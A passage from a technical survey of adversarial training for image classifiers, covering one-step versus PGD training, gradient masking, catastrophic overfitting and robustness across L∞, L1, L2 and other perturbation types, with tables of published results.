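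Avoiding label leaking didn't make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with the least-likely-class attack and tested it against multi-step attacks:

| Attack at test time | Ordinary training, attack at 2 | One-step training, attack at 2 | Ordinary training, attack at 16 | One-step training, attack at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step to the least likely class | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
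| Many steps to the least likely class | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

At a budget of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44 points against the one-step attack but by less than 1 point against its multi-step version. In the first row, accuracy did not fall when the budget increased eightfold, which is already a warning sign.

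### How a network can spoil a one-step search

FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the loss is linear over the allowed region. If the loss curves, its value after an FGSM step is roughly

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² · sᵀHs

Here g is the gradient, s is the list of its signs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The linear term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², so doubling the budget doubles the size of the curvature term relative to the linear term. This fits what Mądry and colleagues found when they trained networks with FGSM. At large budgets, the networks had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on clean images. At smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train with.

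Training changes the curvature, however. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a flexible network can reach a low one-step training loss either by becoming robust or by curving the loss so sharply near each image that a single step misses the worst changes. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking.

Suppose a colour value is 100, the budget is 8, and the loss rises as the value increases from 100, peaks at 103 and is low again at 108. FGSM follows the upward slope at 100 and jumps to 108, where the loss is low, so training has nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 102 and then 104, where the slope reverses, so it stays near the peak.

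Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of curvature in Kurakin and colleagues' network. The one-step attack produced 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack produced on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. That version had larger gradients on average, so its loss had not become flat.

Adding a small random step before the gradient step, with half of the 16/256 budget for each, raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

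An attacker without access to the adversarially trained network could fool it more often than a one-step attack that used the network itself. Images built to fool a different network, Inception v4, produced an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for images built on the target. Images built on the adversarially trained network were also unusually weak against Inception v4. Training had made the attack produce worse adversarial examples, which is different from making the network resist good ones. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

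### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by building some of the training attacks on other networks. In Ensemble Adversarial Training, each batch uses attacks on either the network being trained or one of several pretrained networks, chosen at random. The pretrained networks' weights are fixed, so the new network can't weaken attacks built on them. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16/256. The last column is the lowest accuracy under 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

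| Training of Inception v3 | No attack | One-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble with two other networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble with three other networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

The method gained about 7 points against transferred attacks and reduced gradient masking. A larger network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the networks they attacked.

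Ensemble adversarial training didn't protect against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Under multi-step attacks, and under the attack with a random first step, error rates were about the same as for the network trained only on its own one-step attacks. The theoretical guarantee covers only transferred attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. Stronger transfer attacks soon appeared, and in a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best one by then lowered their most robust network's accuracy to 22% at 16/255.

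### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training seemed ineffective until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work with a small change. They started each attack at a random point within the budget, then took one gradient step and clamped the result to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, using several step sizes and starting points, and tested them against 50-step PGD with 10 random starts.

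| Training attack at 8/255 | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With a step of 10/255, one-step training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for 7-step PGD with the same time-saving techniques.

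The networks that scored 0% first became moderately robust, then lost all robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting is slower and lowers accuracy only on attacked test images, whereas after catastrophic overfitting PGD also succeeds on the training images.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports the collapse of an 18-layer residual network trained with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been solving the inner maximization problem well.

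They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in the region and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse in a much smaller network, which shows how it can happen. The network had one convolutional layer with four filters and was trained using FGSM at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies fine noise. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, and the network replaces negative values with zero. A little random noise made nearly half of those values positive, which activated parts of the network that had contributed nothing to the original gradient.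 Setting this one filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

The researchers couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in alignment in deep networks. The collapse is well established in those networks, but the edge-detector explanation only shows how it can happen.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by making the training examples more varied. FGSM started from the original image moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. As evidence, they found that PGD attacks on collapsed networks tended to change pixels by amounts between zero and ε.

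Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs perturbations that vary within the allowed region. They ran PGD, then pushed every pixel change to +ε or −ε before training on the image. The resulting network scored 50.64% under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The variety therefore isn't necessary, provided that the attack finds good signs for the pixel changes.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the total change smaller. Some pixels start on one side of the original value and step back towards it, and the clamp shortens many other moves. If a is the step size divided by ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

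ε · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

With the recommended step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255, a is 1.25 and the typical change is about 7.1/255. With a step of 16/255, a is 2 and the formula gives the full 8/255, which fits the collapse Wong and colleagues saw at that step size. Smaller changes stay closer to the image, where the loss is more nearly linear.

If this is right, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should work just as well. With early stopping, it scored 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. Training with a random start therefore uses slightly weaker attacks than the stated budget allows, which may be one reason it still scores several points below PGD training.

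### Where one-step training breaks down

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Early stopping preserved some robustness at larger budgets. At 16/255, the random-start network with early stopping had 22.24% accuracy, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD training. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, but at a larger budget than FGSM training did.

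The largest budget at which the training methods perform equally well depends on the data. For photographed house numbers, it was 4/255. But on MNIST, Wong and colleagues trained a small network at a budget of 0.3 with the random-start method, and it scored 88.77% under PGD, almost as high as the 89.90% from PGD training. They also computed exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, without relying on any attack, and got 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training.

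How well a network trained on one attack resists another also depends on the network's architecture. *SORA* (2026) tests the random-start method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under 10-step PGD, one 18-layer network scored 47.16%, while a WideResNet scored 0.06%. A second 18-layer design averaged 15.95% with a standard deviation of 22 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

A collapsed network can also fail against the attack it trained on if the budget changes. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting. Its FGSM-trained network, with a training budget of 8/255, gave these results:

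| Attack budget | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% |

An FGSM attacker does much better here with 3/255 than with 5/255. The larger step carries most images past the region of high loss, as in the example with the colour value. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a related problem in 2016, when networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget. To address this, they drew a random budget between 0 and 16/255 for each training image.

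### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to attack a batch of training images with a few PGD steps after each epoch and stop training when accuracy on them suddenly drops. This limits the loss of robustness, but the developer may have to stop before the network has learned the task well. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, early stopping left the FGSM-trained network with 71.14% clean accuracy, about 11 points below the PGD-trained network.

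GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255 and gave the same clean accuracy as 10-step PGD. The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower. It also doesn't stop robust overfitting, since training for more than 30 epochs still slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

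N-FGSM uses larger random noise and leaves out the clamp after the gradient step. MultiGrad comes from work that omits attack updates where the gradient is negligible. SORA, the method that gives the 2026 paper its name, adjusts the step size to the curvature. It compares the slope of the loss in the attack direction before and after the step, using gradients that training has to compute anyway. If v is the second slope divided by the first, the maximum step for the next batch is

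0.02 / (1 − v)

with a cap of twice the budget. In practice, v is a running average over batches. If v is 0.5, the maximum step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If v falls to zero because the loss has levelled off by the end of the step, the maximum falls to about 5/255. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and the maximum, so the network can't adapt to one step length.

The paper trained networks with these methods on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 10-step PGD at their training budgets:

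| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | No attack, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGrad | 66.49% | 48.22% | 36.65% | 0.00% | 74.87% |
| N-FGSM | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% | 61.20% |
| SORA | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% | 67.66% |

The paper's version of this comparison lists MultiGrad's AutoAttack score at 8/255, which is 43.33%. The 48.22% above is the PGD score from the paper's fuller results.

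MultiGrad is within a point of the others up to 12/255, then loses all its robustness at 16/255. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher at 16/255 than at 12/255, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the 16/255 network. At 16/255, SORA is 6.5 points more accurate than N-FGSM on clean inputs and 2.1 points less accurate under attack, so its overall accuracy is higher unless attackers alter more than about three quarters of the inputs.

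None of these remedies works reliably on every dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, N-FGSM trained at 8/255 scored 1.90% under AutoAttack. Using a smaller step size raised its PGD score on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered its score on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign stayed below 9% under PGD on PathMNIST at every penalty strength tested.

Without special tuning, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, the best result for a one-step method, but 10-step PGD training reached 50.70%. SORA also trailed N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet, scoring 14.31% against 16.58%. One-step training has thus become a good substitute for PGD on familiar datasets at moderate budgets, but developers still have to check for collapse on new datasets.

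### The case for PGD as a universal first-order attack

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradients. If Mądry and colleagues are right that PGD is close to the best such attack, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. Their evidence was that PGD runs from different starting points reached similar losses.

The similar final losses are informative because the runs ended at different points. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. Along the line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD therefore seems to find many separate local maxima with similar losses, and another gradient-based search would probably end at one of them.

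The conjecture doesn't rule out a much higher peak that gradient methods can't easily find. Mądry and colleagues compare this situation to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an unlimited attacker could. Since nearly all practical optimisation in deep learning uses gradients, they consider first-order attackers a natural class to defend against.

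Their networks held up against algorithms they hadn't trained on. One test replaced the cross-entropy loss with a loss from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Under this attack, the CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate, compared with 45.8% under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy. The MNIST network was 94.0% accurate with the new loss and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. Attacks transferred from other networks reduced accuracy less than PGD did on both datasets.

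Later attacks support the conjecture for the CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 44.04%, less than 2 points below the original PGD score. But the conjecture doesn't extend to gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, which lowered the accuracy of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues' MNIST network to 11 points below its PGD score. The conjecture is also unreliable for defences that interfere with gradients.

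### From PGD scores to AutoAttack scores

The 2026 paper tested many training methods against FGSM, 10-step PGD and AutoAttack. For these CIFAR-10 networks, the training and attack budgets were both 8/255. NuAT is a one-step method with a penalty that smooths the network's output around each image.

| Training method and network | FGSM | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD, 18 layers | 54.38% | 50.60% | 46.15% |
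| TRADES, 18 layers | 54.16% | 50.88% | 46.50% |
| 2-step PGD, 18 layers | 53.33% | 46.86% | 42.30% |
| N-FGSM, 18 layers | 53.32% | 48.73% | 43.95% |
| NuAT, 18 layers | 53.10% | 50.28% | 45.90% |
| NuAT, WideResNet | 56.08% | 29.37% | 7.13% |
| FGSM, 18 layers | 69.65% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

In the first five rows, the networks score 4.4 to 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so PGD overstates robustness by about the same amount for each. Both attacks rank the five networks in the same order. The gap is similar for PGD-trained networks on other datasets, at 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on PathMNIST.

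The drop varies too much between networks for a developer to just subtract 5 points from a PGD score. NuAT's WideResNet loses 22 points, while its smaller network loses only 4.4. Hou and Liu's networks lose 12 and 20 points, and Wang and Zhang's lose far more. A large gap is a sign that a network has made the PGD search less effective, and only a stronger attack can reveal the gap.

The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the training algorithm when the network can easily learn to make the training attack ineffective. Replacing FGSM with AutoAttack at test time lowers the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by 70 points, but the PGD-trained network's by only 8. How close the training attack comes to the worst allowed change matters more than how many steps it takes. Training with N-FGSM, which takes one gradient step, produces a network that is more accurate under AutoAttack than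 one trained with two PGD steps.

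## Attacks measured by another norm or that change the image in another way

An attacker can make changes that training did not cover, for instance by changing a few pixels a lot when the developer trained against small changes to every pixel, or by rotating the image. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a network's accuracy was 71% under L∞ attacks, 16% under L1 attacks and 9% under small rotations and shifts. Training on several kinds of change at once recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the network then usually resists each kind less well than one trained on that kind alone.

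### Three budgets for the same image

An epsilon describes an attack only if its norm is also given. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and recent work such as *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still trains on all three. The table shows five ways to use one of these budgets in full on an image's 3,072 colour values.

| Change to the image | Largest single change | L2 length | L1 length |
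|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget, 8/255 on every value | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2 budget, spread evenly | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L2 budget, all on one value | 127.5/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 budget, spread evenly | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |
| L1 budget, all on twelve values | 255/255 | 3.46 | 12 |

The L1 length of the L∞ attack is eight times the L1 budget. But an L1 attacker can turn four black pixels white, which is far outside the L∞ budget. None of the three regions contains another.

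A developer could enlarge the budget in one norm until it covers every change allowed under another. An L2 budget of 1.74 covers every L∞ change of up to 8/255. Covering every L2 change of up to 0.5 would require an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image grey.

Robustness to L∞ and L1 attacks can imply robustness to L2 attacks. An attack on a linear classifier with weights w can lower the margin by up to its budget times ‖w‖₁ for L∞, ‖w‖₂ for L2, or the largest absolute weight for L1. Since ‖w‖₂² is never more than ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute weight, a classifier that withstands an L∞ budget of a and an L1 budget of b also withstands an L2 budget of √(ab). If a is 8/255 and b is 12, this L2 budget is 0.61, more than the usual 0.5.

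Deep networks seem to behave similarly. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, compared the volumes of the three regions and concluded that L∞ and L1 are the pair that matters at the usual budgets. A method that trains only on those two norms had 67.5% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, slightly more than the 66.0% of a method that trains on all three. When they raised the L2 budget to 1.5, well above 0.61, the two-norm method scored 25.5% and the three-norm method 35.7%.

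An L1 budget also lets the attacker choose how to spread the change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget at 4 on CIFAR-10 and capped the change to any single value. Without the cap, one L1 attack fooled an ordinarily trained 18-layer network on 96.0% of the images that the network had classified correctly. With a cap of 16/255, it still fooled the network on 92.7%.

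Without a cap, the same attack had a 28.5% success rate against a network trained on L∞ attacks, and even a cap of 64/255 prevented more than one in twenty of those successes. This fits the geometry, because L∞ training already protects against small changes, so the attacker needs larger ones. But the evidence is mixed. A second L1 attack kept nearly all its successes on that network at 64/255, and all of them on an L∞-trained ImageNet network at 4/255.

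### A sparse attack on the digit network

Sharma and Chen attacked the 2017 MNIST network, trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3, with an attack that favours changes to few pixels. The elastic-net attack looks for the image x that minimises

c · f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Here x₀ is the original image, and f(x) is high until a network gives a wrong answer with a chosen level of confidence. The constant c weights fooling the network against keeping the change small. The L1 term, weighted by β, pushes most pixel changes to zero. With β = 0, the method becomes a well-known L2 attack. Sharma and Chen used β = 0.01, the largest and most effective value they tried.

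Sharma and Chen gave the attacker no access to the robust network. They ran the attack on three ordinarily trained networks of the same design, then showed the resulting images to the robust one. They used 1,000 test digits and counted any wrong answer as a success. The perturbation sizes are averages over the successful images.

| Attack | Success rate | Largest single change | L2 length | L1 length |
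|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.3 | 270.5 |
| L2 attack | 99.1% | 0.94 | 5.6 | 78.7 |
| Elastic-net, high confidence | 99.6% | 1.00 | 5.8 | 57.7 |
| Elastic-net, lower confidence | 94.5% | 0.97 | 4.2 | 34.3 |

An L∞ attack that changed all 784 pixels by 0.3 would have an L2 length of 8.4 and an L1 length of 235. The network still classifies about nine in ten digits correctly under L∞ attacks of that size, but almost none under changes that are shorter in both L1 and L2. The thresholds in its first layer may explain this, because they erase a change of 0.3 to a black pixel but let through a change of nearly 1.

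Sharma and Chen conclude that L∞ alone is a poor measure of how visible a change is. Their evidence is sample images rather than tests on people, and the comparison with PGD at 0.8 is weak because an attacker with that budget can erase the digit entirely. A larger L∞ training budget would not have helped, because it would have to be close to 1 to cover these attacks, and their retraining failed above 0.3.

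### Features that are safe in one norm and fragile in another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data no classifier can resist both kinds of attack. They used the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In the earlier example, the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 1,000 weak features with η = 0.1. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which uses its whole budget, but can lower the sum of the weak features, which averages 100, by only 2.

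Combining the features doesn't help, because the two attackers can make opposite classes look the same. The L∞ attacker can lower every weak feature by 0.2 in inputs from class +1. The strong feature is still +1 in 95% of these inputs, but the weak features now have a mean of −0.1. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature in inputs from class −1. The strong feature is then also +1 in 95% of these inputs, and the weak features still have a mean of −0.1.

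The two sets of attacked inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier that labels most of the first set correctly must label most of the second set incorrectly. The same holds with the classes swapped. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. They arranged the features in a grid and let the second attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier can resist the second attack by ignoring those positions, but then it depends on the weak features, which the L∞ attacker controls. The average error rate is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

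These proofs show that a conflict can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs, which Tramèr and Boneh note are much more complex than this dataset.

### Training on several kinds of change

To measure the conflict in real networks, Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training in two ways, both of which run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy trains on the altered image with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all the altered images equally.

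They also needed a faster L1 attack, because the steepest step under an L1 limit changes only one pixel value, which makes ordinary PGD slow. Their attack changes all the values with the largest gradients at once.

On CIFAR-10 they trained the wide residual network from the 2017 experiments, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

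| Training attacks | No attack | L∞ | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L∞ and L1, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| L∞ and L1, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

At these budgets, robustness transfers much better from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, one network could match the specialists and reach 66.2% in the last column. The best network is 5 points short of that, and its clean accuracy is about the same as the specialists'.

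Robustness barely transferred between L∞ attacks and attacks that rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The L∞-trained network scored 8.9% under rotations and shifts, and a network trained on those scored 0.0% under L∞ attacks. Joint training with the max strategy reached 65.7% on both, compared with a possible 71.0%.

All the jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks classified every training image correctly under attack, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they can't learn features that withstand both attacks.

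Joint training was harder on MNIST. Networks trained separately at L∞ 0.3, L1 10 and L2 2 scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% under their own attacks, but the best joint network resisted all three attacks on only 52.4% of digits, almost 20 points below the 71.8% that seems possible judging by the separate networks. Part of the reason is thresholding, which gives any pixel below the threshold a gradient of zero. An L1 or L2 attack could raise that pixel above the threshold, but an attacker following the gradient has no indication that this would help.

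The joint networks learned such thresholds, which protected against L∞ attacks but only hid the gradients from the other two kinds of attack, as attacks that don't use gradients showed. Training on many-step attacks therefore doesn't always prevent gradient masking.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. If the full attacks would lower a linear classifier's margin by a and b, the mixture lowers it by βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network was nearly as resistant as this linear result predicts. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0% when they mixed L∞ and L1 changes.

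The argument doesn't apply to rotations, which don't work by adding to the pixel values. Combining rotations with L∞ changes lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. So a model trained on each kind of change separately is still vulnerable to an attacker who combines them.

### Larger budgets can weaken transfer

Testing each type of attack at only one budget can mislead, because any network looks robust to an attack that is too weak. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used a range of budgets instead. They trained 50-layer residual networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and tested them against 32 attacks of five types: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG attacks, which alter the image's JPEG-compressed form, and elastic attacks, which warp the image as if it were printed on rubber.

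Elastic training at the larger budgets generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks and lowered it against all the other types. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L∞ training against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against every other type.

The group then added attacks that use simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) scores a network on each type of attack by adding up its accuracy at six budgets and expressing the sum as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by networks trained on that type. The last column averages the scores for six types that these networks never saw in training: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. The L2 budgets below are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

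| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞ at 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞ at 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞ at 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞ at 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞ at 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2 at 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
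| L2 at 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Increasing the L∞ training budget improves every robustness score up to 4/255. Going from 8/255 to 16/255 raises the L∞ score by 6.5 but lowers the L2 score by 12.0 and the score on unforeseen attacks by 4.7. The advice to train somewhat above the expected attack budget therefore needs a caveat, because the extra budget can make the network more vulnerable to an attacker who uses a different norm.

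L2 training looks like the better default when the kind of attack is unknown. The L2 network trained at 4.7 matches the L∞ network trained at 4/255 under L∞ attacks and scores 4.5 higher on unforeseen attacks, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. The highest score on unforeseen attacks in the table is still about half of what training on those attacks would give.

### Joint training since 2019

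Later methods have improved only a little on the max strategy when networks of the same size train from scratch. Jiang and Singh compared several on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network, AutoAttack and the usual three budgets. Their method, RAMP, makes the network's predictions on L1-attacked images resemble its predictions on L∞-attacked versions of the same images, wherever the L∞ predictions are correct. It also mixes into the adversarial update the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction.

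| Method | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over the max strategy is about as large as the variation between runs. Larger networks and more data made a bigger difference. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a much larger network that was already L∞-robust and had been trained on extra images, it resisted all three attacks on 53.3% of images. For two other combinations of budgets, *S2O* (2026) reports a further gain when RAMP includes a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

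Training on several norms also helps a little against attacks of other kinds. Jiang and Singh tested wide residual networks against six such attacks, including fog, snow and elastic warping. Networks trained on a single norm resisted all six on 12.8% of images for L1, 16.2% for L2 and 19.1% for L∞. Networks trained on several norms did so on 24.4% of images with the max strategy and 26.1% with RAMP.

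*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark, gives a more favourable picture of transfer. It fine-tuned networks that others had pretrained on large datasets, using six small datasets and L∞ attacks at 4/255. It then tested them on clean images, L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and common corruptions such as blur. Across 80 combinations of network and loss, the rank correlation between accuracies on different kinds of test averaged about 0.8. On two of the six datasets, the best combinations were over 80% accurate on every kind of test.

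So a developer who picks a better starting network can expect gains against most kinds of change at once. But the correlation only shows how networks compare with each other, so even the best one can have low accuracy. The L1 test was also fairly mild, with a budget of 75, compared with the 255 that Jiang and Singh used on ImageNet.

Colour changes conflict with L∞ robustness much more sharply. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) trained CIFAR-100 networks jointly on norm-bounded attacks and attacks that shift an image's colours. A network trained only on L∞ attacks scored 25.5% under L∞ attacks.

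| Joint training method | L∞ at 8/255 | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG, an earlier method | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

Norm-bounded attacks mostly add fine detail, while colour attacks change large areas smoothly. TaFD uses this difference to predict the kind of attack with a small classifier, then sends the image to a part of the network trained for that kind. TaFD achieves the best balance of the three methods, but still loses nearly half the L∞ robustness of a model trained only against L∞ attacks.

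Xie and colleagues also proved that some conflict is unavoidable for small changes. For a model to tell classes apart, its loss has to rise at some minimum rate along a direction u that matters for the task. If the model also ignores colour, the gradient of the loss has to be perpendicular to every colour direction. Suppose u has length 1 and its component perpendicular to the colour directions has length 0.8. The gradient then has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long to produce the same rise along u, so a small L2 attack raises the loss by 25% more. The proof doesn't cover the L∞ norm, so it supports the experiment only by analogy.

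### A bound on the loss under an unforeseen attack

These experiments test attacks that researchers already had in mind. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked what training can guarantee about attacks that the developer didn't foresee. They describe a threat model as a rule N that assigns to each image x the set N(x) of versions an attacker can produce. The source threat model, S, is the one used in training, and the target threat model, T, is the one the attacker uses.

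Let S be the set of changes allowed in training and T the set available to the attacker. An attack is foreseen if T lies inside S, in which case the worst-case loss under T is no higher than under S. It is unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. For a network trained on L∞ changes of up to 8/255, an attack is unforeseen if it raises the L∞ budget to 16/255, or if it can use either the original L∞ changes or any L2 change of up to 0.5.

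Let L_N(f) be the average worst-case loss of network f under threat model N, over all the images the network might meet, and let L̂_N(f) be the same average over the training images. Dai and colleagues define the generalization gap as L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) and split it in two:

[L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

The theorem concerns the first bracket, which is the loss added by the mismatch between training and attack. The second bracket is the loss added by moving from training images to new ones, and it grows during robust overfitting.

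The bound treats the network as a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier g. The variation of h under a threat model N is

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. Suppose g changes its output by at most σ times the change in features, and the loss changes by at most ρ times the change in output. Theorem 4.2 then amounts to

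L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

For each image, the proof compares the worst version in T with the worst version in S. Since T contains S, both lie in T, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition of V. Multiplying this maximum by σ and then ρ bounds the difference in loss, and averaging over images gives the result.

In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues treat the whole network as h, so g is the identity and σ is 1. For cross-entropy, ρ is √2. If the network's outputs vary by 0.5 on average under the target attack, the average loss under that attack can be at most 0.71 higher than under the source attack. That is about ln 2, the loss when the correct label has a probability of one half, so the bound isn't of much use unless the variation is quite small.

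### How variation grows with the budget

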